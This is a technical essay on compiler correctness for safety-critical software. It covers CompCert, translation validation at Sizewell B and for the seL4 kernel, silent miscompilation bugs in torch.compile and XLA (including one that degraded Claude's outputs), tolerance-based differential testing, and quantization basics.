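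CompCert's code generally runs twice as fast as GCC's without optimization and about 10% slower than GCC's at the lowest level of optimization. Leroy and colleagues found it about 20% slower at a higher level. An engineer who would otherwise turn optimization off, as MTU did, therefore gets faster code from CompCert. CompCert does worse on large matrix calculations, which make up most of a neural network's computation, because it lacks the loop optimizations they need.

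Undefined behavior is the most serious limitation, since a single bad array access can void the guarantee. MTU addressed it with Astrée, another AbsInt product, which analyzes C source code for such errors. Astrée is designed to report every possible error of this kind, so if it reports none, the program meets the theorem's condition. It may also raise false alarms, which engineers must investigate. The analysis is easier for control software than for most programs, because safety rules usually restrict or forbid recursion and allocating memory at run time.

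## Checking the binary instead of the compiler: Sizewell B and seL4

Translation validation lets engineers keep an ordinary compiler and prove that each binary it produces matches its source, instead of using a verified compiler such as CompCert. British engineers did this in the early 1990s for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. In 2013 researchers did it for seL4, an operating-system kernel whose C source had already been verified.

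### Checking one optimization

An optimizing compiler might turn the four instructions on the left into the three on the right. All the numbers are 32-bit unsigned integers, and `<< 2` shifts a number's bits two places to the left, which multiplies it by 4.

| Line | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | t = a * 4 | t = a + b |
| 2 | u = b * 4 | v = t << 2 |
| 3 | v = t + u | return v |
| 4 | return v | |

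A validator can check this result without knowing how the compiler arrived at it:

1. It runs both versions on symbols instead of numbers. The first returns 4a + 4b and the second 4(a + b), and both results wrap around at 2^32.
2. It asks a solver for values of a and b that make the two results differ.

The two formulas give the same result for all 2^64 pairs of inputs, because they are equal in ordinary arithmetic and so leave the same remainder after division by 2^32.

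Now suppose the compiler did the same with division, replacing a/4 + b/4 with (a + b)/4. Integer division discards the remainder, so when a and b are both 2, the original returns 0 + 0 = 0 and the new version returns 1. The solver would find such a pair, and the validator would reject the translation.

This kind of check would also have caught the bug in Ubuntu's compiler, which the US Air Force's method of recompiling and comparing would miss.

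Samet's *A Study in Automatic Debugging of Compilers* (1977) described a system for proving individual translations correct, even if the code had been optimized, and for locating the error if the proof failed. Amir Pnueli and colleagues introduced the term "translation validation" for this method in 1998, after the Sizewell B engineers had finished their comparison. George Necula applied it to GCC's optimizations in 2000.

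### Two translations into one language

Sizewell B, in Suffolk, has supplied electricity since 1995. Its primary protection system monitors the reactor and, if it detects an unsafe state, drops the control rods to stop the chain reaction. Four separate channels each decide whether to shut down, and the system follows the majority. The system as a whole may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, according to Ulbrich's lecture slides in *Verlässliche Systemsoftware* (2024). A secondary system of analog circuits serves as a backup.

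The engineers stored the compiled program in PROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power. *Demonstrating Equivalence of Source Code and PROM Contents* (Pavey and Winsborrow, 1993) outlines a way to show that the chips contained a faithful translation of the source. Pavey and Winsborrow both worked for Nuclear Electric, the utility that built the station.

They could not reconstruct the original source from the binary, because compilation discards too much information. Instead, they translated both the source and the binary into a third language, the input language of an analyzer called MALPAS. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, the laboratory that commissioned the study behind DeCCo, had developed MALPAS to analyze critical programs. Most of the source was in PL/M, a simple language for Intel processors. Ulbrich describes the comparison in roughly these steps:

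1. Engineers split the contents of the chips into the units that the compiler had originally produced, and disassembled them.
2. A program replaced memory addresses with variable names, using a table it took from the source. It then translated the assembly code into the MALPAS language.
3. Another program translated the PL/M source into the same language.
4. MALPAS worked out, for each piece of code, a formula for the outputs in terms of the inputs.
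5. The tools matched each source statement with the instructions that implemented it, using function calls, loops and branches as landmarks. Engineers matched the doubtful cases by hand.
6. MALPAS checked whether the instructions always produced the result that the source statement required.

For the statement `total = a + b`, for example, the compiler might produce three instructions that load `a` into a register, add `b`, and store the result in `total`. The requirement from the source is that `total` must end up equal to `a + b`. The instructions give the formulas `total = a + b` and `register = a + b`. The tools can drop the second formula because the requirement doesn't involve the register, and the first formula matches the requirement. If the compiler had stored the result in the wrong variable, MALPAS would have reported a "threat", meaning a case in which the instructions break the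 requirement.

Pavey and Winsborrow call the technique "highly automated". Ulbrich agrees that much of the work was automated but says other parts, especially marking which statements belonged together, needed considerable manual effort. The disassembler also couldn't handle floating-point instructions, so the engineers had to deal with those separately.

Another mathematical weakness of the translation was that it gave all integers the same type, whether they had 8, 16 or 32 bits. Engineers added the widths by hand where they thought it mattered. In 8-bit arithmetic, 200 + 100 wraps around to 44. If the source specified a 16-bit addition and the compiler produced an 8-bit one, formulas without bit widths would give 300 for both, and the error would go unnoticed.

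### What the Sizewell B comparison found

The protection software had about 100,000 lines, some of them in assembly language. The comparison tools were built for PL/M-86, the version of PL/M for Intel's 8086 family. Ulbrich does not say how many lines the tools covered.

Ulbrich reports 11 differences between the source and the binary, one of which was a serious compiler defect. These numbers come from a 2001 doctoral thesis, and Nuclear Electric never officially published the results, so they deserve some caution. A separate analysis of the source with MALPAS had produced about 2,000 comments, none of which identified a possible malfunction of the protection system. That analysis could not have revealed a compiler defect, because it did not cover the binary.

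The effort spent on the comparison alone does not appear to be public. Ulbrich puts all the independent checking of the software at about 250 person-years, which also included document reviews, analysis of the source and some 55,000 randomly generated tests. Westinghouse, the system's maker, had already spent about as much on its own checks. A British government study group urged the organizations involved to write down their experience of licensing the system while people still remembered it (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, 1998).

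A faithful binary also reproduces every mistake in the source. The Independent reported that a group of software safety experts called it "unsatisfactory" to depend on a program of 100,000 lines, and warned of gaps in the evidence that the program met its specification. Comparing the binary with the source could not supply the missing evidence.

British nuclear engineers have kept both kinds of check. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, lists compiler validation, static analysis and statistical testing among the independent checks planned for the protection system of the UK EPR, the reactor design used at Hinkley Point C. AtkinsRéalis (2020), the engineering company hired to evaluate that system, expected its analysis to be the largest formal proof yet completed with MALPAS.

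### Turning the seL4 binary into logic

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. seL4 is a small kernel, with about 9,500 lines of C and 600 of assembly language. Its developers had proved, in over 200,000 lines of the proof language Isabelle/HOL, that the C code meets its specification. The proof assumed that the compiler translates the C code correctly.

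In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), Sewell, Myreen and Klein extended the seL4 proof to the binary that GCC 4.5.1 produced for ARM processors. They had first compiled the kernel with CompCert, but CompCert's proof and seL4's might define C differently, which was the problem Heiser described. They therefore checked GCC's binary against the definition of C in the seL4 proof.

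The C function in one of their examples computes the average of two unsigned integers, i and j, as `(i + j) / 2`. GCC translates it into three ARM instructions:

```
add r0, r1, r0
lsr r0, r0, #1
bx  lr
```

The first adds the two inputs, which arrive in registers r0 and r1. The second shifts the sum one bit to the right, which halves it and discards any remainder. The third returns to the caller.

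A tool called a decompiler converts these instructions into a mathematical function. It relies on a formal model of the ARM processor from the University of Cambridge, which researchers had tested extensively against real chips. For each instruction, the decompiler proves a small theorem about how the instruction changes the registers and memory. It then combines the theorems. The result here is

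avg(r0, r1) = (r1 + r0) >>> 1,

where >>> 1 means a shift of one bit to the right. The decompiler also proves that if the processor starts at the first instruction, it will reach the return address with this value in r0. Later steps can therefore work with the short formula and ignore the long processor model.

The decompiler needs special handling for the stack, the memory where a compiled function keeps values that don't fit in registers. In C, these values are ordinary local variables, but in the binary, reading or writing them looks like any other memory access. Sewell and Myreen's team made the decompiler identify which instructions use the stack and treat it separately from other memory. This works because the seL4 source never takes the address of a local variable, a restriction that many other C programs would break.

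### Graphs, solvers and loops

The C source and the decompiled binary both become graphs with three kinds of nodes. One kind changes a variable, another branches two ways on a condition, and the last calls a function. An arrow to the next node replaces features such as C's `break`.

On the C side, the graph also contains tests for undefined behavior, such as the use of a null pointer. A failed test leads to a node called Err. The existing seL4 source proof shows that the kernel never reaches Err, so the validator may assume this. The check would be weaker without that proof.

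The validator then compares the graphs one function at a time. It assumes that the C function and the binary function start with the same inputs, and uses SMT solvers to search for a case in which their results differ. SMT solvers resemble the SAT solvers used to check circuits, but can also handle 32-bit arithmetic and the contents of memory directly. If a function calls another, the validator treats the called function as a black box that returns the same result for the same inputs, and checks it separately.

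For the averaging function, the solver finds no difference between (i + j) / 2 in the source and (r1 + r0) >>> 1 in the binary. Both give the wrong average when the sum overflows. If i is 4,294,967,295 and j is 1, the sum wraps around to 0, and both return 0 instead of 2,147,483,648. Because the translation is correct, only a proof about the source would expose the programmer's mistake.

Loops are harder because a solver can't write out a formula for every possible number of rounds. If a loop always runs four times, the validator can prove that a fifth round never starts and then treat the four rounds as code without a loop. This works even if the compiler has replaced the loop with four copies of its body.

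For other loops, the validator looks for a pair of points, one in each version, where the two executions meet on every round. Suppose that a C loop adds up an array a of four-byte integers, using an index i and a running total s. The compiler may drop the index and instead keep the address p of the next element. The two versions then match if their totals are equal and

p = a + 4i.

The equation holds at the start, when i is 0 and p is the address of the array. Each round adds 1 to i and 4 to p, so if the equation holds on one round, it holds on the next. Both versions also add the same element to the total. By induction, they match on every round, so the solver only has to check the start, one typical round and the exit from the loop.

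The validator finds such relations by trying candidates. For 33 of the kernel's 43 loops, the first plausible candidate worked. The other ten took an average of 15 attempts, and one of them took 84. A poor guess wastes time but cannot make a wrong translation pass, because a separate checking step must confirm the relation. Pnueli and colleagues had recommended this division between search and checking, although the two parts still share some code in the seL4 tools.

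### How much of the kernel passed

Sewell and colleagues ran the check at two of GCC's optimization levels:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the binary | 11,736 | 12,299 |
| Pairs of functions to compare | 260 | 225 |
| Proved equivalent | 234 | 145 |
| Proof failed | 0 | 18 |
| Proof abandoned | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the proofs | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

There are fewer pairs than the 540 functions in the source because GCC merges many functions into their callers. At level 1, the successes include every function that the earlier source proof covered. Of the 26 abandoned pairs, 21 operate directly on the hardware, three have nested loops, and two belong to an optional faster path through the kernel.

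At level 2, the kernel's usual setting, most of the 18 failures occurred because GCC had restructured a loop so much that the validator found no matching points. Many more functions also came to include hardware operations that the method could not handle. A user who wanted the proved binary therefore had to use level 1, which made system calls 15–20% slower.

The check found no compiler bugs. This is weaker evidence that GCC is reliable than it may seem, because the seL4 team had already run into compiler defects and avoided the known ones by rearranging code, choosing compiler versions and turning off certain options.

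The check did expose some mismatches between the rules of C that GCC follows and those the proof uses. C lets a compiler assume that a program never uses the same memory for two incompatible types of data. A kernel has to break this rule when it reuses one object's memory for another, and a compiler that relied on the rule could reorder the writes and corrupt the new object. The kernel functions that reuse memory passed the check, which is good evidence that GCC had not made such a harmful reordering in this binary. *Translation Validation for seL4* (Sewell and Myreen, 2013) presents this protection as one of the method's main attractions. The binary only has to match the meaning that the source proof used, so the method guards against a weak language standard or a wrong definition of C as well as a broken compiler.

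### What the seL4 check takes for granted

Like the source proof, the check leaves out the kernel's assembly routines and direct hardware access. It covers the binary only as a file, so the loader that copies the binary into memory remains in the trusted base.

The tools are not fully verified themselves. The step that turns the decompiled functions into graphs has no proof, and the checker does not verify that the search step merged functions correctly. A solver error could also make the checker miss a difference. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) addresses part of this problem with a formal version of the proof rules, intended to let Isabelle/HOL recheck the result.

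The researchers also had to change the kernel's source in a few places. A C compiler may leave unused bytes between the parts of a data structure, and the validator could not handle this. They removed the gaps by changing some data types to 32-bit integers, which used slightly more memory. They also rewrote a function whose repeated tests created too many paths for the solvers.

### Other processors and a military helicopter

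The 2013 proof applied only to ARM, and the version of seL4 for Intel's x86 processors had no proof even of its source code. The developers later extended the binary check to 64-bit RISC-V processors. As of 2025, the proofs for 64-bit x86 and 64-bit ARM cover the C source but not the binary, so users of those versions still have to trust the compiler.

The US military tried seL4 in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program that the research agency DARPA started in 2012. Boeing put the kernel on the mission computer of its Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. In the trials, a team of professional attackers received control of the software that handled a camera and tried to break into the rest of the software, but they could not get past the kernel.

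The trials tested whether seL4 keeps programs apart, so they provide little evidence about the compiler. They could have missed a miscompilation that did not break this separation. The proof about the binary also helps only if it covers the vehicle's kernel version and processor. The link to nuclear weapons is even weaker, because Evans concluded that Sandia's weapon processors could not run the full kernel.

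### The cost of checking every binary

CompCert's users don't have to repeat its six person-years of proof, but a validator has to run again for each new binary. For seL4 compiled at optimization level 1, the proofs took about an hour on a single processor core of that era, and decompilation took another six to eight hours. Most of this is computer time, which costs far less than the manual matching at Sizewell B.

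False alarms are the larger drawback. When a validator can't prove that a translation is correct, engineers have to find out whether the compiler made an error or the validator was too weak. If the validator was too weak, they can improve it, rewrite the source, or lower the optimization level. Engineers who use a verified compiler rarely face this choice.

A new compiler version can also require changes to the decompiler. Sewell and colleagues changed versions of GCC a few times during the project, and each time they had to adjust the part that works out how the binary uses the stack. But unlike CompCert's developers, they did not have to prove anything about new optimizations. Sewell's doctoral thesis emphasizes this flexibility and also adapts the tools to study timing.

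False alarms are less of a problem if engineers restrict the source. Peleska and Haxthausen's *Object Code Verification for Safety-Critical Railway Control Systems* describes a fully automatic check for railway software written within a fixed framework. The check lets engineers use any off-the-shelf compiler without an expensive validation of the compiler first. The software for Sizewell B and seL4 was also unusually simple, since Sizewell B used a plain language and seL4 had no complicated loops.

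The balance depends on how often the software changes. A team that builds new software several times a day could hardly wait eight hours for each check or investigate frequent false alarms. A weapon program that certifies a new binary every few years could do both, and would need to run the full check only on the version it intends to field.

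## Silent errors in neural network compilers: torch.compile and XLA

Neither torch.compile nor XLA has an overall correctness proof or a validator like the one researchers built for the seL4 binary. Their developers rely mainly on testing. Since 2023, users and researchers have found hundreds of bugs that the tests missed, and many of these bugs change a network's answers without warning.

### From Python to a fused loop

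The following Python function multiplies two arrays element by element, adds a third, and replaces negative results with zero:

```python
def f(x, w, b):
    return relu(x * w + b)
```

Suppose each array has 1,000 half-precision (16-bit) numbers. TorchDynamo, the part of torch.compile that captures the graph, steps through the function's Python instructions with placeholders instead of numbers and records each array operation. The graph here has three operations: multiply, add and ReLU.

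*Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why capture is harder for larger programs. A graph is valid only under certain conditions, such as the arrays having the same number format as before. TorchDynamo turns these conditions into checks called guards, which the program runs before each later call. If a guard fails, torch.compile compiles the function again. The graph ends at any step that TorchDynamo has to leave to ordinary Python, such as a branch that depends on a computed number. If the function changes something outside the graph, such as a counter, the compiled program has to make the same change.

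A second component, TorchInductor, rewrites the graph and generates code. It may split a complicated operation into simpler ones, and it decides how to lay out arrays in memory and which operations to fuse. The three operations above become one loop:

```
for i = 0 to 999:
    t = x[i] * w[i]
    t = t + b[i]
    y[i] = max(t, 0)
```

For a GPU, TorchInductor writes this loop in Triton, a language with its own compiler. For a CPU, it writes C++, which GCC or Clang then compiles. A bug in any of these compilers can affect the network too.

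XLA does similar work for TPUs, Google's AI chips. A TPU has a small, fast memory next to its arithmetic units, so XLA cuts large arrays into tiles and runs all the fused operations on each tile before writing the result back. Toulme's *From JAX to VLIW* traces the compilation of eight lines of code in JAX, a Google framework, into 250 bundles of TPU instructions in five fused routines. Google does not publish the source code of its TPU compiler, so outsiders cannot review it the way Sandia's reviewers expect.

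### When fusion skips a rounding

Fusion can change a result even if no one has made a mistake. Half precision has 11 significant binary digits, so between 2,048 and 4,096 it can represent only even whole numbers. Let x = 29, w = 73 and b = −2116, all of which fit the format exactly:

| Operation | Three separate routines | One fused routine |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply 29 by 73 | 2117, stored as 2116 | 2117 |
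| Add −2116 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU | 0 | 1 |

The separate multiplication has to write its result to memory as a half-precision number. The product, 2117, lies halfway between two such numbers, 2116 and 2118, and the usual rounding rule picks 2116. The fused routine keeps the product in a 32-bit register, which can hold 2117, and rounds only at the end. Its answer is exact, but a unit of the network that was off in the original program is now on.

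*Explanation of Automatic Fusion Module Precision Consistency*, from the documentation of the AI toolkit CANN, argues on these grounds that fusion makes a chain of operations no less precise. That is a reasonable argument for a simple chain, but some programs rely on two copies of a calculation being wrong by the same amount. *FMAs (and softmax (and floating point)) considered harmful*, a post by PyTorch developers, gives this example:

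```python
def f(x, scale):
    max_scaled = x * scale
    return torch.exp(max_scaled - x * scale)
```

The function subtracts a product from itself and should return e^0 = 1. Suppose x and scale are both 65,556, in single precision. Their exact product is 4,297,589,136, and the nearest single-precision number is 112 higher. The uncompiled program rounds both products identically, so they cancel. Compiled code may round the first product but compute the second with a fused multiply-add, which subtracts the exact product. The difference is 112, and since e^112 is too large for single precision, the function returns infinity.

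Real networks do something similar when they compute softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. They subtract the largest score from every score before taking exponentials. The developers write that they have never guaranteed the same numerical results from compiled and uncompiled code, and that compiled code may round less often.

The `emulate_precision_casts` option in PyTorch restores the skipped roundings. PyTorch's *Enable emulate_precision_casts for mobilenetv2_100* turns it on for a training benchmark that had failed its accuracy test in half precision, and the benchmark then passed.

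A compiler may skip a rounding step, but a result outside the range that the source program allows is a bug. PyTorch doesn't define this range precisely, so its developers often have to decide case by case whether a difference is a bug. *Torch.compile _softmax in MultiheadAttention does not return same value as eager*, a post on the PyTorch forum, identifies the operation responsible for a difference but asks whether it is expected behavior or a bug.

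### 116 silent bugs in torch.compile

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, collected 2,542 reports that mention torch.compile from PyTorch's public issue tracker, covering April 2023 to April 2025. They removed feature requests, crashes, duplicates and anything the developers considered expected behavior, which should exclude most permitted changes. This left 116 confirmed bugs that had silently given wrong results:

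| Type | Bugs | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 44 | The compiler translates an operation incorrectly |
| Memory | 39 | The compiled code reads or writes the wrong data |
| Graph | 23 | The compiler captures the wrong graph or reuses an old one |
| Other | 10 | Wrong precision, wrong settings or a bug in another tool |

One operator bug affected polygamma, a mathematical function with an integer parameter n. PyTorch uses a special routine when n is 1, but TorchInductor's C++ code used the general formula, which is less accurate in that case. The result was only slightly wrong, so a user could easily have mistaken the error for ordinary rounding.

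Many memory bugs involve two names for the same data. In PyTorch, an array y can be a "view" of another array x, which means that it shares x's memory. If the program replaces every number in y with its absolute value, x should change too, but in one bug the compiled code changed only y. Other memory bugs involve layout, the order in which data is stored. One program stored a table with three rows and two columns one column at a time, so the second column began at position 3, counting from 0. The compiled code started reading that column at position 1, where it would have begun if the table had been stored one row at a time.

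In the clearest graph bug, a small network adds 1 to a counter at each call and returns the next entry in the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. After compilation, six calls returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5. The guards had not checked the counter properly, so the program reused an outdated graph. A network compiled once, with nothing that changes between calls, would avoid this kind of bug, but the operator and memory bugs could still affect it.

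The "other" group includes a setting that let GCC use unsafe mathematical shortcuts, much like `-ffast-math`. PyTorch's developers treated the resulting differences as a bug, although they accept other differences in rounding.

PyTorch's developers marked 296 issues as high priority in the year to April 2025. Of these, 57 (about 19%) were silent errors in torch.compile, almost as many as its crashes. In one case, a bug kept the language model OLMo from training properly. These counts don't measure how often torch.compile gives wrong answers, because they depend on what users noticed and reported.

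Li and colleagues also tested five existing tools for finding bugs in network compilers, using 77 of the 116 bugs. They counted a bug as found if one of a tool's tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. Together the tools found 26 bugs, or 33.8%, and the best two found 12 each. No tool found any of the 15 graph bugs. Most tools compile a network, run it once and compare the output with the uncompiled version's. This test would miss the counter bug, since the first four answers are right. The tools also missed 13 bugs in single operations that at least one of them had tested, because those bugs appeared only with unusual inputs or settings.

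The researchers then wrote their own tool, AlignGuard. A language model reads the report and fix for an old bug, identifies what triggered it, and adds the same pattern to PyTorch's existing tests. AlignGuard found 23 new bugs, all confirmed by the developers, who marked 14 as high priority. In one of them, the program doubles an array x, copies it into a larger array c, swaps two columns of c, and adds the result to x. If a row of x starts as (0, 1), doubling changes it to (0, 2) and the swapped copy is (2, 0), so the sum should be (2, 2). The compiled program returned (4, 0), as if the swap had also changed x, because the compiler failed to track which arrays must stay separate.

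### Bugs in capturing the graph

Yuan and colleagues studied only TorchDynamo, examining 123 bugs from reports filed between June 2024 and June 2025. Of these, 88 caused crashes, 28 silently gave inconsistent results, and 7 made compilation take too long. The period overlaps with that of Li and colleagues' study, so some bugs may appear in both. Crashes are easier to notice than silent errors, so silent errors probably make up a larger share of all TorchDynamo bugs than of the reported ones.

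Almost half of the bugs, 57, arose while TorchDynamo was stepping through the Python code with placeholders. Python's flexibility makes this difficult. For example, a programmer can define when two objects of a new type count as equal. In one bug, the compiled program used Python's default rule instead of the programmer's when it tested whether two objects were different.

Yuan and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of the root causes and had it write new tests. The tests exposed 23 more bugs in recent versions of PyTorch, 15 of which had been confirmed by the time of the paper. A validator that starts from the captured graph would miss every bug of this kind, because the graph is already wrong.

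### The XLA bug that affected Claude

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's language model Claude complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) attributes the complaints to three overlapping faults, including a bug in XLA's compiler for TPUs.

Claude writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99, and picks one of those at random. Sorting all the tokens is slow because the model is spread over many chips, so on TPUs Anthropic used an operation called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the k most probable tokens but may make mistakes among the least probable ones.

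In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU version occasionally dropped the most probable token. The model calculated probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits, but a TPU's vector units work in 32 bits. An XLA setting, `xla_allow_excess_precision`, is on by default and lets the compiler use the longer format to save time. Some operations therefore used rounded probabilities and others unrounded ones, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable.

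A simplified example shows how a token can disappear. Suppose the most probable token has probability 0.7512, which bf16 rounds to 0.75. One operation finds the highest probability in 32 bits and gets 0.7512. Another keeps only tokens whose rounded probability is at least 0.7512. Since 0.75 is less than 0.7512, it removes even the top token.

XLA's default settings permit this mismatch, so it is not a miscompilation. Anthropic added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code to handle the mismatch properly and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also masked a real compiler bug that made approximate top-k return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could drop the most probable token.

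Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company returned Haiku 3.5 to the old code on September 4 and Opus 3 on September 12. It did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the bug there.

Several things made the bug hard to find. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's benchmarks did not show the decline that users had noticed, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The other two faults were producing different symptoms at the same time. One sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst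 hour, and the other sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic tests of individual functions. A test that compared approximate top-k with an exact version at the batch sizes used in production might well have caught the bug, but it could also have missed it, since a small test leaves out the neighboring operations that made the bug appear.

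Anthropic switched to exact top-k, which was only slightly slower, and moved some more operations to 32-bit precision. It also worked with Google on a compiler fix and began running quality checks continuously on its production systems.

A model's answers can get worse for reasons other than the compiler. *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (2026), a blog post about later complaints, reports that Anthropic traced a month of problems with its programming tool Claude Code to three changes in the product, not to the systems that run the model.

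### Google's search for bugs in its TPU compiler

*XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google team's methods have since led to fixes for more than 142 bugs in the same compiler, most of them silent, with another 103 findings under review. Two of the bugs had caused customer failures comparable to Anthropic's.

In the first case, a customer's evaluation scores fell by a factor of 100 after a compiler update that fused a convolution with a sum. A fused routine like this may visit the same tile of the output several times. It must store a partial sum on the first visit and add to it on later visits, so partial sums of 3 and 4 should give 7. To save a few bytes, the compiler left out the record of visited tiles whenever one particular loop ran only once. This rule did not account for another loop that returned to the same tile, so the second visit replaced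 the 3 with a 4. Google's automatic checks had flagged the problem a few days earlier, but engineers had not yet installed a fix.

In the second, a search system lost about 30% of its top-ranked results because a fused routine failed to reset its running totals at the right points. This time a fix was already on the way when the customer complained.

Other bugs came from number formats. One program wrote to position 5 of a 300-element array and also changed position 261, because the compiler had numbered the positions with 8-bit integers, which wrap around after 256 values. Another program converted 1.75 to a whole number and back, which gives 1, and then computed a running total of four copies. The result should have been 1, 2, 3, 4, but XLA's shortcut for running totals ignored the conversion, so its result began with 1.75, 3.5.

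Skipped rounding can also destroy exactly what a program is trying to measure. Some training methods compute the rounding error of a number x as

r = x − round(x),

where the program rounds x to 16 bits and converts it back to 32. For x = 2117 in half precision, r should be 2117 − 2116 = 1. In one fused routine, XLA kept x in a 32-bit register and skipped both conversions, so it computed x − x = 0. All 131,072 values of r in the array came out as zero. The graph still showed both conversions, and the error arose only when XLA turned the fused operations into machine instructions.

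This error was hard to locate because it disappeared when engineers split the routine to inspect it. The separate routines had to write intermediate results to 16-bit memory, which restored the rounding. Cano and colleagues therefore paused the chip inside the intact routine and read its registers. They fixed the problem by forcing the rounding in that routine alone. The error came from the same kind of default policy as Anthropic's first mismatch, and it shows that even a permitted optimization can make a program useless for its purpose.

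XLA's developers already had nearly 200,000 test cases, and one pass through them on the various chips and simulators takes more than a million runs. But there are far more possible combinations of operations, array sizes, tile sizes and compiler settings than test cases. In a sample of about 200,000 graphs that Google runs in production, over 40% had more than 10,000 instructions, even with each fused routine counted as one. Some errors show up only after long training runs, which are too expensive to repeat for every compiler change.

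Google now gets many of its tests from its autotuner, which tries different tile sizes for important fused routines to find the fastest. Cano and colleagues made it also compare each version's output with that of the default version. They also use teams of AI agents that read the compiler's source code, write tests for suspicious parts, and propose small fixes for engineers to review. Of the bugs fixed through these automated searches, 43% were in the code that generates low-level instructions for the TPU's main cores, and 25% were in the steps that simplify and rewrite the graph. A proof that covered only the graph rewrites would therefore leave out a large share of the errors.

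*Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes spending $10,000 in an afternoon using AI to hunt for miscompilations. A few days later, Lebar estimated, with a very large margin of error, that newer tools could find each serious bug for perhaps a fifth of the cost.

### Comparing outputs within a tolerance

Most of these bugs came to light through differential testing, which means running two versions of a program on the same input and comparing the results. The researchers who tested C compilers with random programs could require identical checksums. For networks, developers usually accept an output a if it is close enough to a reference output r:

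|a − r| ≤ atol + rtol × |r|.

Here atol is an absolute tolerance and rtol is a relative one. *When AllClose Fails* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers usually choose both based on experience or the number format.

No single choice works well everywhere, because the rounding error of a sum depends on the numbers that go into it, not just on the result. For n numbers, the error can be as large as roughly

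(n − 1) × u × (|x1| + … + |xn|),

where u is about 0.00000012 in single precision. Suppose that a network adds 1,000 numbers, each close to 1 or −1, and that they almost cancel. The formula gives a limit of about 0.12, although the actual error is usually much smaller. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the test could reject correct code. With a tolerance of 0.12, it would accept a bug that changed the answer from 0.01 to 0.1.

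Developers sometimes mistake a bug for rounding error, or rounding error for a bug. In 2021, users of Hugging Face's Transformers library noticed that a measure of training error varied with the batch size, and the difference was attributed to rounding. The cause was a bug in the library's training code, which developers didn't fix until 2024. But when Zhan and colleagues examined 20 reports of suspected precision problems in Triton, they found that 16 were ordinary rounding and four were bugs.

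Their tool, RENDER, replaces the fixed tolerance with one calculated for each output. It reruns the program on the input that caused the disagreement and tracks the lowest and highest values that rounding could give each number. In the multiply-add-ReLU example, half-precision rounding could put the product anywhere from about 2114 to 2118. After the addition and the ReLU, the result could lie between 0 and about 2, so both 0 and 1 are acceptable. A reference result outside the range points to a bug.

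RENDER classified all 20 reports correctly, while rerunning the programs in higher precision settled 15. RENDER also correctly classified six of seven cases involving larger parts of networks. In the seventh, the error caused by a bug fell within the calculated range, so RENDER classified it as rounding.

Random test inputs can also lead to the square root of a negative number, and often do, which gives the special value NaN ("not a number"). NaN does not equal itself, so two correct programs appear to disagree. If both programs overflow to infinity, they appear to agree even if one contains a bug. Cano and colleagues avoid much of this by working backwards through the graph to find a safe range for each input. They consider this step essential because, in their experience, engineers stop paying attention if even 5% of the alarms are false.

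To reduce false alarms further, Google's tool for locating errors first compares a fused routine with an unfused version on the same chip. If the two differ, it compares the fused routine with a slower reference program. The routine passes if it matches either one. XLA compiles both the fused and the unfused version, so the tool will miss a bug that affects both in the same way.

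## Quantization: what rounding a network's weights changes

Quantization deliberately rounds a network's numbers so that they take fewer bits, whereas a compiler that fuses operations changes the rounding as a side effect. A network's answers can therefore change even if every tool in the toolchain works correctly.

Engineers accept this because it greatly reduces the memory and computation a network needs. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory for a network's numbers by a factor of 4 and the computation needed to multiply matrices by a factor of 16, according to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021). These reductions matter most on small computers with little power. For example, Tesla designed its Autopilot Hardware 3.0, a computer for cars, to run 8-bit networks, according to *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*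 (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020). The computer in a drone or missile has similar limits, but little seems to be public about the number formats that weapon networks use. None of the studies below tested a network from a weapon.

### Scale, zero-point and clipping

The usual method stores each number x as a whole number q with b bits:

q = clamp(round(x/s) + z, 0, 2^b − 1).

The scale s is the size of one step. The zero-point z is the whole number that represents 0. This representation must be exact because networks often pad the edges of an image with zeros. The clamp replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 2^b − 1 with 2^b − 1. The program computes s × (q − z) to recover an approximate value of x.

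With 8 bits, a scale of 0.02 and a zero-point of 50, the format covers numbers from −1.00 to 4.10. It stores 0.537 as 27 + 50 = 77, which stands for 0.54, so the rounding error is 0.003. Within the range, rounding error is at most half a step, or 0.01. The number 5 would need q = 300, but the largest available value is 255, which stands for 4.10, so the clipping error is 0.90.

A scale of 0.04 with a zero-point of 25 would extend the range to 9.20 and store 5 exactly, but it would double the largest possible rounding error. With a fixed number of bits, engineers can reduce clipping error only by risking more rounding error, and vice versa.

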